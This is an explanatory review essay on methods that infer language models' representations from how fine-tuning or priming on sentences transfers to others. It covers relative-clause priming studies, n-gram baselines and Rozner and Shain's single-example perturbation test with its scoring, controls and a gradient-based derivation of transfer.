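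Fine-tuning has some difficulties similar to those of probes and DAS. A fine-tuned model also computes hidden states that the original model would not have produced. Transfer can result from shared words and tokens rather than the concept, much as a probe can rely on the identity of a word. Random labels would not expose these shortcuts because the training uses no labels, so the experimenter has to choose sentences for which the shortcut and the concept would produce different patterns of transfer.

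## Relative clauses and an early test that a word-counting model passed

Several years before single-example perturbation, linguists tried to infer what language models represent from how the models learn. Following the logic of structural priming, they fine-tuned a model on sentences with one grammatical structure and checked whether other sentences with that structure became more probable. Two critics later reproduced most of the results with a model that only counts short runs of words, which weakened the results as evidence that language models represent grammar.

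### Fine-tuning as priming

These studies measure surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a word after the words before it:

$$\text{surprisal}(w_i) = -\log p(w_i \mid w_1 \ldots w_{i-1})$$

With natural logarithms, a word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 0.7, and a word with a probability of one in a thousand has a surprisal of 6.9.

The method comes from van Schijndel and Linzen (2018), in *A Neural Model of Adaptation in Reading*. They wanted to predict how fast people read, since people slow down at unexpected words and adjust their expectations as they read. Their model was an LSTM, a network that reads one word at a time and carries a hidden state from each word to the next. It had been trained on 90 million words of Wikipedia, and they updated its weights once after each new sentence. On ten stories, this lowered its perplexity, a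 measure of average surprisal, from 141 to 87. The updated model's surprisal also predicted the reading times of 181 people, and adding the original model's surprisal did not improve the predictions.

Much of that improvement could come from words that recur in a story. To separate words from structure, van Schijndel and Linzen used the dative alternation, the choice between "The boy threw the dog the ball" (a double object) and "The boy threw the ball to the dog" (a prepositional object). They fine-tuned the LSTM on 100 double-object sentences mixed with 1,000 unrelated ones. At the best learning rate, perplexity fell by 94% on prepositional-object sentences with the same words, and by 84% on double-object sentences with new nouns and verbs.

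The 84% suggests that the model learned something about the structure, but the new sentences also resembled the training sentences in their function words (such as "the", "that" and "by") and general shape, which could account for some of the fall. The result also depended on the learning rate. At ten times the rate, the model lost more of its gain on structure than on vocabulary. At a hundred times the rate, its perplexity rose into the billions, the same kind of collapse that Rozner and Shain later had to avoid.

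### From priming to a measure of similarity

Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen (2019), in *Using Priming to Uncover the Organization of Syntactic Representations*, adapted this method to measure how similarly a model represents two structures. They reasoned that if training on structure X makes structure Y more probable, the model represents X and Y similarly.

They applied it to relative clauses, which modify a noun. In "The conspiracy that the employee welcomed divided the country", the clause "that the employee welcomed" modifies "conspiracy", and "the conspiracy" is understood after "welcomed", in an empty position called a gap. The study used seven structures.

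| Structure | Example |
|---|---|
| Object relative, unreduced | The conspiracy that the employee welcomed divided the country. |
| Object relative, reduced | The conspiracy the employee welcomed divided the country. |
| Passive relative, unreduced | The conspiracy that was welcomed by the employee divided the country. |
| Passive relative, reduced | The conspiracy welcomed by the employee divided the country. |
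| Active subject relative | The employee that welcomed the conspiracy searched the buildings. |
| Coordination, object-matched | The conspiracy welcomed the employee and divided the country. |
| Coordination, subject-matched | The employee welcomed the conspiracy and searched the buildings. |

The two kinds of coordination use nearly the same words as the relative clauses but have no gap. Object-matched coordination often makes little sense. For example, it can describe a conspiracy as welcoming a person.

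Prasad and colleagues trained the models on 20 sentences of one structure and tested them on 50 sentences of each structure. The training and test sentences shared function words and some modifiers, but no nouns or verbs. The sentences varied in grammatical number and in whether they included adjectives and adverbs, to keep the models from simply learning that, say, the third word is always "that". The experiment used 75 LSTMs, with five network sizes, three amounts of training text (2, 10 and 20 million words), and five samples of text for each combination.

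The raw measure is the fall in average surprisal on Y after training on X:

$$A(Y \mid X) = \text{Surp}_{\text{before}}(Y) - \text{Surp}_{\text{after } X}(Y)$$

This has a built-in bias, because a structure that starts out more surprising has further to fall. If Y improves more than Z after training on X, Y may simply have been less predictable at the start. Prasad and colleagues therefore fitted a straight line that predicts the fall from the initial surprisal,

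$$A(Y \mid X) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{Surp}_{\text{before}}(Y) + \varepsilon$$

and subtracted the part that the initial surprisal explains:

$$AE(Y \mid X) = A(Y \mid X) - \beta_1\,\text{Surp}_{\text{before}}(Y) = \beta_0 + \varepsilon$$

They called the remainder the adaptation effect. Initial surprisal was measured relative to its average, and the slope $\beta_1$ was 0.061, so they subtracted 0.061 from the fall in surprisal for a structure that began one unit above the average.

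For all seven structures, the adaptation effect was larger on new sentences with the same structure than on sentences with the other structures. The difference ranged from 0.20 for reduced passive relatives to 0.51 for unreduced object relatives. After training on one kind of coordination, the effect was also 0.35 larger on the other kind than on relative clauses, even though sentences of one kind usually made sense and those of the other often didn't.

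Relative clauses also grouped together, but much more weakly. The effect of training on one type was only 0.08 larger on the other types than on coordination. Prasad and colleagues took this as a sign that the models track whether a sentence contains a gap, which no single word marks.

The study further divided object and passive relatives by whether the clause was passive and whether it was reduced. The adaptation effect was largest when the training and test sentences matched in both, and 0.31 smaller when they matched in neither. Matching only in passivity helped slightly more than matching only in reduction. This fits the grammar, since leaving out "that" changes a sentence less than making it passive does.

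### What untrained models could already do

Shared function words could explain much of this. Every unreduced passive relative contains "that", "was" and "by", for example, so a model might get better at predicting new ones just by raising the probability of those words. To check, Prasad and colleagues repeated the experiment with LSTMs that had seen no text except the 20 sentences. Such models change far more in response to 20 sentences than trained ones do, so the researchers divided the adaptation effect within a class of sentences by the effect outside it and compared the ratios. A ratio above one means that training on some members of the class improves predictions of other members more than predictions of non-members.

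Even in the untrained models, the ratio was above one for all three classes the study examined. The trained models had higher ratios for sentences with the same type of relative clause and for sentences that matched in reduction, so something beyond the function words in the 20 sentences must have contributed. For relative clauses in general, the trained models did no better than the untrained ones, probably because every coordination sentence contains "and" and no relative clause sentence does. The study's own control therefore removed the evidence that the models track gaps.

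Another result fits poorly with the idea that the measure detects grammar. The ratios fell as the amount of training text rose from 2 to 20 million words, although one would expect a model to learn more grammar from more text. Prasad and colleagues concluded that the models' ability to track abstract properties declines with more data.

They also tested whether the measure predicts how well a model handles grammar. In "The farmer that the parents love swims", a model should give "swims" a higher probability than "swim". A model that groups object relatives with other relative clauses might do better at this because it could learn from the more common types. They found no such correlation. Either the similarity was too weak to help, or the models do not use it to predict the verb, in which case it would fail Harding's use condition.

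### A word-counting model and shuffled sentences

The untrained models could use only what they found in 20 sentences. Kodner and Gupta (2020), in *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models*, asked whether a model could pass the test if it had learned a good deal about English but no syntax. By syntax they mean the hierarchical structure of phrases, not the order in which words tend to follow one another.

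An n-gram model fits that description. It estimates the probability of the next word by counting how often short sequences of words occur in a text. It can learn that "the" often follows "that", but it cannot represent a clause inside another clause. Kodner and Gupta used 20 such models, which counted sequences of up to four words, with the same training and test sentences as before. They built the models from smaller samples of text than the LSTMs were trained on, because an n-gram model gives recent sentences no extra weight and 20 sentences would hardly change the counts from a large corpus.

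For their other baseline, they used the trained LSTMs from the original study and shuffled the words of each sentence before fine-tuning on it. This destroyed the syntax of the 20 sentences but kept their vocabulary. The test sentences stayed in their normal order.

| Comparison | Original LSTMs | n-gram models | LSTMs, shuffled sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same structure improves more than others | 7 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
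| Exception | none | unreduced passive relatives | subject-matched coordination |
| Training on relative clauses helps other relative clauses more than coordination | yes | no significant difference | yes |
| Training on coordination helps other coordination more than relative clauses | yes | yes | no, the reverse |
| Effect when passivity and reduction both match, minus effect when neither does | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.22 |

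The n-gram result of six out of seven includes object-matched coordination, for which the advantage was not statistically significant. The models therefore clearly passed on five structures, the sixth was inconclusive, and they failed on the seventh. The shuffled sentences gave a significant advantage for six structures.

The two baselines also complement each other. Shuffled sentences gave the largest relative advantage on unreduced passive relatives, where the n-gram models failed. With shuffled sentences, relative clauses grouped together but coordination did not, while the n-gram models showed the reverse. Kodner and Gupta suggest that the original LSTMs passed everywhere because they used both word order and vocabulary.

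They attribute the success of the shuffled sentences mainly to the requirement that most sentences make sense, which could mean that the words in each structure also tend to behave alike in other texts. But the seven versions of a sentence have almost the same nouns and verbs, so these words do little to identify the structure. The function words probably matter more. An unreduced passive relative still contains "that", "was" and "by" after shuffling. No other structure in the study has this combination, which may be why the unreduced passive relative showed the largest advantage.

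### Why smaller effects did not rescue the test

The baselines' effects were smaller on average than the LSTMs', which could be used to defend the original study. But the study had counted any significant difference in the right direction as success, and had not said how large an effect must be to indicate syntax. Kodner and Gupta argue that a researcher who applied the same reasoning to the n-gram models' results would have drawn the same conclusions.

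Not all of the effects were much smaller when the sentences were shuffled. The advantage for matching in both passivity and reduction was still about 70% of the original (0.22 against 0.31). The rest might come from syntax or from ordinary word order, and the experiment cannot separate the two. Kodner and Gupta did not show that vocabulary and word order together explain the whole original effect. Showing that would require a baseline that has both but lacks syntax.

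Their shuffled baseline also shows less than they claim. They call it a non-syntactic model, but before fine-tuning it has the same weights as the LSTMs under dispute. If those LSTMs represent syntax, so does the baseline. The baseline does show that fine-tuning on sentences without syntax can produce the supposed sign of syntax. The n-gram models are stronger evidence, because they cannot represent hierarchical structure.

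Kodner and Gupta propose repairing the test with a measure of success that such baselines fail. They would also include grammatical nonsense in the style of Chomsky's "colorless green ideas", so that words that often occur together no longer reveal the structure. Removing every shared word, including function words, would be safer still, but it would leave few constructions to study and might leave the model nothing to generalise from. More radically, they suggest dropping artificial sentences and giving models practical tasks, such as answering questions about natural text, that require them to parse difficult sentences. A model that solves these might as well have syntax for practical purposes, but a linguist still could not tell from its success whether two constructions share a representation, which is what priming was meant to reveal.

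Untrained models are therefore not a sufficient control. An effect that appears only in the trained model must come from training, but training also teaches a model which words follow which, and changes can spread along those regularities too. The same limit applies to single-example perturbation. Rozner and Shain report near-chance transfer in untrained models, which rules out the architecture alone as the explanation. For syntax, they also use closely matched sentences that lack the construction as a control.

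### Priming without changing the weights

An experimenter can also prime a model by putting one sentence in front of another, as in experiments with people. The weights stay the same, and the model's predictions change only because it has the earlier sentence in its context. Sinclair, Jumelet and colleagues (2021), in *Structural Persistence in Language Models*, measured this for the dative alternation and for active and passive sentences. They compared the probability of a target sentence $T_X$ after a prime of the same structure, $P_X$, with its probability after a prime that has the same content in the other structure, $P_Y$:

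$$\text{priming effect} = \log p(T_X \mid P_X) - \log p(T_X \mid P_Y)$$

For example, the target "The professor sent the tea to the band" should be more probable after "A pilot bought a pie for an attorney" than after "A pilot bought an attorney a pie". Since the target is the same in both cases, its initial surprisal cancels out. Sinclair and colleagues object to the regression Prasad and colleagues used to account for initial surprisal, because it assumes a linear relationship with constant spread around the line, and they found neither in their own data.

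In their main, strictly controlled set of sentences, primes and targets had no nouns or verbs in common, and no pairs of words that people associate with each other. If one sentence used "a", the other used "the". If one prepositional dative used "to", the other used "for", so primes and targets in the dative alternation had no words in common. Passive sentences all need "by", but the auxiliary could alternate between "is" and "was".

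Many of the models showed some priming, but only GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL showed it for all four structures. In GPT-2 Large, the matching prime gave the target a higher probability in 81% of cases for passives, 72% for double objects, 65% for prepositional objects and 61% for actives, where chance would be 50%. One small model fine-tuned on dialogue was more likely to produce an active sentence after a passive prime than after an active one, which is a general preference for passive primes and not evidence of shared structure. A preliminary test of three masked models, including RoBERTa, which Rozner and Shain later used, found similar biases.

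These controls address much of Kodner and Gupta's criticism. Shared vocabulary cannot explain the results for datives, and an n-gram model with fixed counts would barely respond to the prime because it uses only the last three words. Still, a prime and target with the same structure also had the same sequence of parts of speech. Sinclair and colleagues therefore made some noun phrases longer, as in "a lady with a red bag". Priming persisted but was often weaker, so the matching sequence had probably contributed to the original effect.

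When they relaxed the controls, priming in GPT-2 large increased considerably. For actives and double objects, repeating only the function words increased it more than repeating the verb or the nouns, unlike in people. Nonsensical primes such as "the iron threw the hero to the chocolate" reduced the effect for passives and double objects and reversed it for actives and prepositional objects. People show similar priming from nonsensical and normal sentences. A model's sensitivity to structure therefore seems harder to separate from words and meaning than a person's. Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair, in *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?*, also found that the rarity of elements in the prime and lexical dependence between prime and target both help explain the effect.

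### Newer results on priming

Priming also affects the text that models write. In *Patterns of Priming in Production*, Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026) had seven open models complete beginnings such as "The student sent the". All seven produced a given type of dative more often after a prime of that type than after no prime or a non-dative sentence. Rates were also lower after a prime of the other dative type. The effect was generally stronger when the new sentence continued with a person from the prime. Completions that copied the prime's structure also repeated more of its words.

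A separate model classified the completions, and it was often wrong about prepositional datives. In a check against human labels for three of the language models, 28% to 50% of the completions it called prepositional were something else. Prepositional primes also contain a word like "to", which a language model might simply repeat. The double-object results are more convincing because that structure has no such word and the classifier was correct for 83% to 94% of the completions it called double-object.

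Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) looked for the source of priming in the hidden states of Llama-2-13B. In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, they gave the model several sentences with the same verb and structure, recorded its hidden state at the verb of the last one, and averaged over many such sequences. Adding this average to the hidden state at the verb of an unrelated sentence shifted the model's preference towards the structure of the original sentences. With averages from layer 15 or later, this worked for all 22 verbs they tested, but at layer 10 it was unreliable. So the model's hidden states contain some information about the structure in a form that transfers between verbs.

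*Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?* (Zhou, Frank and McCoy, 2024), an earlier study by the same three researchers, has the closest link to learning. It compared fine-tuning on a single prime sentence with putting that sentence in the context, and tested both for the inverse frequency effect, in which people show stronger priming from a structure that is unexpected for its verb. Fine-tuning should produce this effect because a less expected sentence has a higher loss and usually changes the weights more.

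After fine-tuning, GPT-2 small showed the inverse frequency effect, reliably for double-object primes and less clearly for prepositional ones. With the prime in the context, all the models showed ordinary priming, but the inverse frequency effect was absent in the three sizes of GPT-2, noisy in Llama 2 and clearest in GPT-3. Zhou and colleagues infer that larger models compute something like an error signal as they read. The result for GPT-2 small is more important for a method based on fine-tuning, because the model responded differently to the same kind of sentence depending on whether it was in the context or in the training data. Priming in context is therefore not a dependable substitute for a test of learning.

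Rozner and Shain describe perturbation as, to their knowledge, the first method to ground representation in its causal effect on learning, and they cite none of these priming studies. In 2019, Prasad and colleagues had already defined the similarity of two structures by the effect of training, and earlier work had also fine-tuned models on a single sentence. Rozner and Shain added the deliberately wrong target. Its effect is easier to trace, because fine-tuning on correct sentences makes similar text more probable for many reasons at once.

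## How the single-example test is carried out

Rozner and Shain build their test from remappings, each of which pairs an original string with an altered one, such as "The man was taller than the boy" with "tall" in place of "taller". The part that changes is the critical region, and the rest of the string is the context. The experimenter trains the model for a few steps to prefer the altered string, then measures how its preferences have shifted on other remappings. The experimenter restores the original weights before training on the next remapping, so that the effects of earlier training don't carry over.

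### Choosing what to corrupt

Rozner and Shain treat a string as a set of tokens with positions, divided into a critical region $R$ and a context $C$. With $o$ for the original string and $a$ for the altered one, a remapping is

$$M = \langle C_o, R_o, C_a, R_a \rangle$$

The definition allows almost any remapping, even one from "A duck quacks" to "Feed the dog", which would probably be meaningless. In all the experiments, the context stays fixed and only the critical region changes.

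The researchers choose which word to alter based on the question. They remove the suffix "-er" to study it, and replace a noun with "glam" to study its senses. In filler-gap constructions, a phrase such as "who" is understood in an empty position later in the sentence, and the researchers fill that position. For example, "I know who the man liked" is complete and should be followed by a full stop, but they train the model to continue with "him".

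### Training on the wrong example

The loss for a remapping is

$$\mathcal{L} = \log p(R_o \mid C_o) - \log p(R_a \mid C_a)$$

Lowering the loss makes the original word less likely and the altered word more likely. If the model gives "taller" a probability of 0.60 and "tall" 0.01, the loss is log 60, or about 4.1. It is zero when the two words are equally likely and negative when "tall" is more likely. Unlike the usual loss, $-\log p(\text{target})$, which can't go below zero, this one has no minimum, because the model can always make "taller" even less likely. Training would therefore never finish by itself, so the experimenter has to stop it, here after one to five steps.

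The two strings go through the model together as a batch of two. Flipping the sign of the gradient at the original word lets a single backward pass lower one word's probability and raise the other's. If a word has several tokens, each counts equally. In masked models, the critical region is hidden during both training and testing, so the model has to fill the gap in "The man was ___ than the boy".

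Rozner and Shain use Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that scales the step separately for each weight. On its first step, Adam moves almost every weight by about the learning rate, whether the gradient is large or small. In one experiment, they update RoBERTa-large once with a learning rate of 0.000003, so no weight changes by more than about three millionths. Even this can affect how the model processes other sentences, because it uses the same weights for all of them.

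### Scoring another sentence

Suppose we have trained the model on "Her brother is older than she is", with "old" in place of "older", and now want to know whether this has affected "The man was taller than the boy". With $p$ for the model's probabilities before training and $\tilde{p}$ for those after it, the score is

$$\mathcal{R} = \log\left[\frac{\tilde{p}(R_a \mid C_a)}{p(R_a \mid C_a)} \cdot \frac{p(R_o \mid C_o)}{\tilde{p}(R_o \mid C_o)}\right]$$

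where $R$ and $C$ now come from the sentence about the man and the boy. Let the probability of "taller" fall from 0.60 to 0.30 and that of "tall" rise from 0.01 to 0.05. Then

$$\mathcal{R} = \log\left[\frac{0.05}{0.01} \cdot \frac{0.60}{0.30}\right] = \log(5 \times 2) = \log 10 \approx 2.30$$

In other words, the odds of "tall" against "taller" have risen from 1 in 60 to 1 in 6. A score of zero means the odds are unchanged, and a negative score means they have fallen. The formula comes from Arora and colleagues, who swapped a hidden state instead of fine-tuning the model.

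A score of 2.30 can come from very different changes. For example, the probability of "tall" could have risen from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand while that of "taller" stayed the same. The score also leaves out every other word. In the example, the combined probability of "taller" and "tall" fell from 61% before training to 35% after it, so 26 percentage points went to other words.

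Masked models give no exact probability for a word split into several tokens, so Rozner and Shain approximate it by scoring the tokens one at a time. For Pythia, the next-word model in the filler-gap experiment, they use only the first token of each continuation.

### From a matrix of scores to clusterability

Each perturbation gives one score for every remapping in the test set. Using each remapping in turn as the training item fills a square matrix, with a row for each training item and a column for each test item. The suffix experiment has 98 sentences, so it has 98 perturbations and 9,604 scores. Here is a small invented matrix with two comparatives and two nouns formed from verbs.

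| Trained on | Tested on "taller" | Tested on "older" | Tested on "teacher" | Tested on "singer" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "taller" | 6.1 | 2.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| "older" | 1.9 | 5.8 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| "teacher" | 0.0 | 0.1 | 6.4 | 1.2 |
| "singer" | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 5.5 |

The training and test items are the same on the diagonal, so those scores only confirm that the training worked. The rest of the matrix need not be symmetrical, and here "taller" affects "older" by 2.3, while "older" affects "taller" by 1.9. Rozner and Shain drop the diagonal and average the two directions for their statistical tests on the suffix.

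Clusterability is the chance that a randomly chosen same-class score is higher than a randomly chosen different-class score. If $W$ is the set of scores within classes and $B$ the set between classes, and there are no ties,

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{\text{number of pairs } (w, b) \text{ with } w > b}{|W| \times |B|}$$

Off the diagonal, the invented matrix has four same-class scores (2.3, 1.9, 1.2 and 0.3) and eight different-class scores, giving 32 comparisons. The three highest same-class scores each exceed all eight different-class scores. The fourth, 0.3, exceeds six of them but is lower than 0.4 and 0.5. Clusterability is therefore 30/32, or about 0.94. A value of 1 would mean that every same-class score exceeded every different-class score, and random scores would give about 0.5. When classes differ in size, Rozner and Shain reweight the calculation to balance them.

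Clusterability depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling them all would leave it unchanged. Models trained at different learning rates can therefore be compared even if their shifts are larger or smaller overall. However, a clusterability of 1 could come from same-class shifts of 0.002 and different-class shifts of 0.001, which are too small to matter, so the sizes of the shifts have to be reported too, as Rozner and Shain do.

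Measuring clusterability also requires knowing which items belong together. That is a reasonable assumption for "taller" and "teacher", but linguists disagree about how to group filler-gap constructions. In the filler-gap experiment, the researchers compare average transfer between conditions instead. Each cell of the transfer matrix averages 125 scores, from five perturbations with 25 test sentences each.

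### What a single example makes possible

The test needs no labelled training set or fitted map, and it takes little compute. An experimenter can also use the same matrix for several questions. After filling it, they can sort the filler-gap sentences by construction, by whether "who" or "what" is missing, or by whether the gap is inside a further clause. The training doesn't use any of these groupings, so the matrix can also reveal structure the experimenter wasn't looking for, whereas a DAS direction depends on the contrast it was trained to control.

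One example also leaves more material for controls. In Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, the data consist of minimal pairs such as these:

- "I know who the man liked", followed by a full stop
- "I know that the man liked", followed by "him"

DAS needs both halves of such pairs, one as the source of each swap and the other as its base. Boguraev and colleagues trained directions at every layer and every position from "who" or "that" onwards. Since the training included the sentences with "that", they had to take their controls from two other tasks, one about subject-verb agreement and the other about verbs with and without objects.

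Rozner and Shain train only on the half with "who", giving it the wrong continuation "him". This lets them test whether the corruption also affects the half with "that". That half is an unusually close control because it differs from a filler-gap sentence by a single word and they score it on the same two continuations.

### How much labelled data the test uses

Each perturbation uses one example, but each conclusion depends on many perturbations. For each model, the suffix experiment uses 98 perturbations, the word-sense experiment 1,606, and the filler-gap experiment 170. The filler-gap perturbations must also be repeated for every stage of training the researchers want to examine. The experiments also need examples whose classes are known. Expert annotators labelled the word senses, and the filler-gap sentences come from templates written for each construction. The claim of data efficiency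 therefore applies to each intervention and much less to the study as a whole.

Labels also affect the training indirectly. For each model and task, Rozner and Shain chose the learning rate and number of steps that gave the highest clusterability on a separate set of labelled items. For filler-gap constructions, they chose the settings that best separated those constructions as a group from the two control tasks of Boguraev and colleagues. For Pythia, these settings were a learning rate of one millionth and five steps. The settings for the masked models were as follows.

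| Model | Suffix: learning rate (millionths) | Suffix: steps | Senses: learning rate (millionths) | Senses: steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| RoBERTa-large | 10 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| ModernBERT, both sizes | 50 | 3 | 30 | 3 |
| GPT-BERT | 500 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

ModernBERT is a more recent masked model, and GPT-BERT is a small one trained on about as much text as a child might encounter.

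Similar arguments have arisen in machine learning over claims that language models could learn a task from a handful of examples. Many researchers making these claims had used a much larger set of labelled examples to choose the wording of the prompt or the training settings. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) argue that this shouldn't count as few-shot learning, since the extra examples could have been used for training. When they chose prompts using only the five examples provided, accuracy on factual questions was 5 to 7 percentage points lower than with the best prompt.

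The word "unsupervised" has caused the same trouble. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello and colleagues (2018) studied methods that are supposed to separate the factors behind an image, such as shape and colour, without labels. The scores for success do require labels, so Locatello and colleagues warn that tuning a method on these scores may substantially bias a study.

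Rozner and Shain reply that they tuned and tested on different items, that the two sets give similar scores, and that the method works well over a range of settings. For RoBERTa-large on the suffix task, clusterability was 0.898 on the tuning items and 0.889 on the test items. If the settings had suited only the tuning items, the score should have dropped more on the test items.

I find this reply convincing on the main worry, that the labels might have created the classes.

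Choosing one of, say, 30 combinations of settings conveys fewer than five bits of information, while sorting 98 sentences into two arbitrary classes can take up to 98 bits. The choice of settings can bring out a distinction the model already makes, but it carries too little information to specify which sentences belong together.

The reply is weaker for concepts that nobody has labelled. The tuning and test items came from the same task, which is the easiest case. In the image study, settings chosen by their score did at least as well as randomly chosen ones 80.7% of the time when the data and the measure stayed the same, but only 59.3% of the time on a different data set. GPT-BERT's best learning rate was 500 times as high for the suffix as for word senses, so settings from one task may not suit another. If an experimenter used settings from another task and found no transfer, the model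 might lack the concept, or the training might have been too weak or too strong to reveal it.

Settings that suit a trained model could be wrong for an untrained one with random weights, so a strict comparison would require tuning both. Rozner and Shain do not say whether they tuned the untrained models separately. "Unsupervised" accurately describes the training example, which has no class label, but not the whole experiment.

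### What the choice of remapping leaves open

Removing "-er" from "taller" puts a plain adjective where a comparative belongs, while removing it from "teacher" puts a verb where a noun belongs. If the corruption of "taller" spreads to "older" but not to "teacher", the model may have a category of comparatives, may only distinguish adjectives from nouns, or may have learned that "than" tends to follow words like "taller" but not words like "teacher". These remappings cannot show which is true, because the two groups differ in all three ways.

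Further remappings could narrow the interpretation. One might replace "more careful" with "careful" and check whether training on "taller" affects it. If it did, the shared element could not be the suffix "-er". If training on "taller" affected only comparatives that end in "-er", the suffix would look more important. However, the experimenter has to think of each alternative interpretation before testing it.

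Sentences can introduce the same kind of ambiguity. If every sentence about the animal duck mentions a pond and every sentence about the food mentions a sauce, transfer within a sense might depend mostly on the topic rather than the word. Rozner and Shain acknowledge that the remappings and controls limit how well the results can be interpreted.

The type of model also limits the choice. The implementation cannot use context on both sides of the critical region to perturb a next-word model, which rules out most tests of word sense for these models. Most widely used language models are next-word models.

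### The controls and what they rule out

Because the test needs so little training, an experimenter can easily add controls by scoring more sentences or repeating the perturbation under different conditions. Each control in the table rules out an explanation only if its result matches the one in the last column.

| Control | What the experimenter does | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | Repeats the test with random weights | Transfer due to the architecture or the tokens alone, if the classes do not separate |
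| Another class | Makes the same kind of alteration in sentences of a different class | A general bias towards the altered word, if transfer is weaker there |
| Other half of a minimal pair | Trains on "I know who the man liked" and tests "I know that the man liked" | Transfer through shared words and continuations, if it is weaker there |
| Unrelated grammar | Tests sentences about agreement or about verbs without objects | A general disturbance of grammar, if these change little |
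| New critical regions | Tests only on continuations that differ from the trained ones | Learning to produce one particular word, if transfer persists |
| Shared tokens | Separates pairs that have a token in common from pairs that do not | Transfer through word pieces, if it persists without them |
| Changed remapping | Removes the context, or trains towards an unrelated word such as "blue" | Dependence on the part removed, if the classes still separate |
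| Another tracer | Replaces "glam" with a different odd word | A peculiarity of "glam", if the results are similar |
| Ordinary text | Compares perplexity on Wikipedia text before and after | Widespread damage to the model, if perplexity barely changes |

The minimal pair allows the most direct correction. Rozner and Shain subtract the transfer to the control half from the transfer to the filler-gap half:

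$$\text{baselined transfer} = \mathcal{R}_{\text{filler-gap}} - \mathcal{R}_{\text{control half}}$$

For example, if training on one filler-gap sentence shifts another by 1.5 and shifts its control half by 0.6 (invented numbers), the baselined transfer is 0.9. The 0.6 estimates how much the shared words and continuations contribute. Subtracting it assumes that they contribute equally in both halves, which is plausible when the halves differ by one word but cannot be checked directly.

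The controls do not include a model that has learned which words tend to follow which but has no grammar, like the n-gram models that Kodner and Gupta used against the earlier priming test. The single-example test cannot be run on an n-gram model, which has no weights to fine-tune. The closest substitute is a copy of the language model saved early in training, when it may have learned common word sequences but not yet the construction in question.

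## Why training on one input changes the prediction for another

Training a model to fill the gap in "A ___ quacks" with "glam" can change its prediction for "The ___ led her ducklings" because both predictions depend on the same weights. If the training step is small, a short calculation gives the size of the change.

### A formula for transfer

For any remapping $X$, let $g(X)$ be the log-odds of the altered word against the original one:

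$$g(X) = \log p(R_a \mid C_a) - \log p(R_o \mid C_o)$$

If $T$ is the remapping used for training, Rozner and Shain's loss is simply $-g(T)$, and their transfer score for another remapping $E$ is the change in $g(E)$. A plain gradient step lowers the loss by adding $\eta\,\nabla g(T)$ to the weights. Multiplying each weight's change by its effect on $g(E)$, which is the matching entry of $\nabla g(E)$, and adding up the products gives the transfer:

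$$\mathcal{R}(E) \approx \eta\; \nabla g(E) \cdot \nabla g(T)$$

The dot stands for the inner product, the sum of the entry-by-entry products. Transfer is large when changing the same weights moves both log-odds in the same direction. It is near zero when the two predictions depend on different weights, or when the positive and negative products cancel out.

Rozner and Shain do not give this derivation, which applies earlier results to their loss. Theorists call the inner product of two such gradients the neural tangent kernel (NTK), and first used it to study infinitely wide networks. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, analysed how learning one example changes a language model's predictions on others. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) states their result for one step of training on input $x$ with answer $y$, and its effect on another input $x'$:

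$$\Delta \log \pi(\,\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta\; A(x')\; K(x', x)\; G(x, y)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model's probability for each word. $G$ describes how the loss pushes the raw score of each word in the training sentence, $K$ describes how those pushes carry over to scores in the other sentence, and $A$ converts scores into log-probabilities. For single-token words that compete for the same gap, the formula reduces to the inner product above. This is because $A$ subtracts the same amount from every word's score, which cancels out of the log-odds, and $G$ pushes "glam" up and "duck" down equally.

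### An example with three weights

Suppose a model has only three weights and the learning rate is 0.1. The gradients below are invented.

| Sentence | Gradient of $g$ | Shift after a plain step | Shift after Adam's first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A ___ quacks" (trained) | (2, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| "The ___ led her ducklings" | (1, 1, 0) | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| "We had roast ___ for dinner" | (0, 1, 2) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

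A plain step changes the weights by 0.1 × (2, 1, 0). This raises the log-odds in the ducklings sentence by 0.1 × (2×1 + 1×1 + 0×0) = 0.3, and those in the dinner sentence by 0.1 × (2×0 + 1×1 + 0×2) = 0.1. The corruption spreads three times as much within the animal sense as to the food sense.

Adam's first step, which keeps little more than the signs of the gradient, would change the weights by 0.1 × (1, 1, 0), giving shifts of 0.2 and 0.1. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, derived the corresponding formula for early training with Adam. For the perturbation loss it becomes

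$$\mathcal{R}(E) \approx \eta\; \nabla g(E) \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla g(T)\big)$$

This formula is not symmetric, unlike the one for a plain step. Training on the quacking sentence shifts the ducklings sentence by 0.2, but training on the ducklings sentence shifts the quacking sentence by 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) includes a proof that one-step influence is symmetric under ordinary gradient descent. Asymmetry in a transfer matrix may therefore come from the optimiser and need not reveal anything about the concepts.

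Adam can even reverse which sentence shifts more. If the last entry of the trained sentence's gradient were 0.001 instead of 0, a plain step would hardly change, but Adam would move the third weight by the full 0.1. The dinner sentence would then shift by 0.3, more than the ducklings sentence. With millions of weights, the effects of many such tiny entries will probably cancel out, but this isn't guaranteed.

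### When the approximation fails

The formula treats $g(E)$ as a linear function of the weights. Its error grows roughly with the square of the learning rate, so it is accurate only for small steps. It also covers only one step, because the gradients change slightly after each update and Adam's next update depends on earlier gradients as well as the current one.

If the approximation holds, halving the learning rate should halve all the transfer scores, which would be simple to check. Rozner and Shain report only that lower rates give smaller effects, so it isn't clear how closely their results follow the formula.

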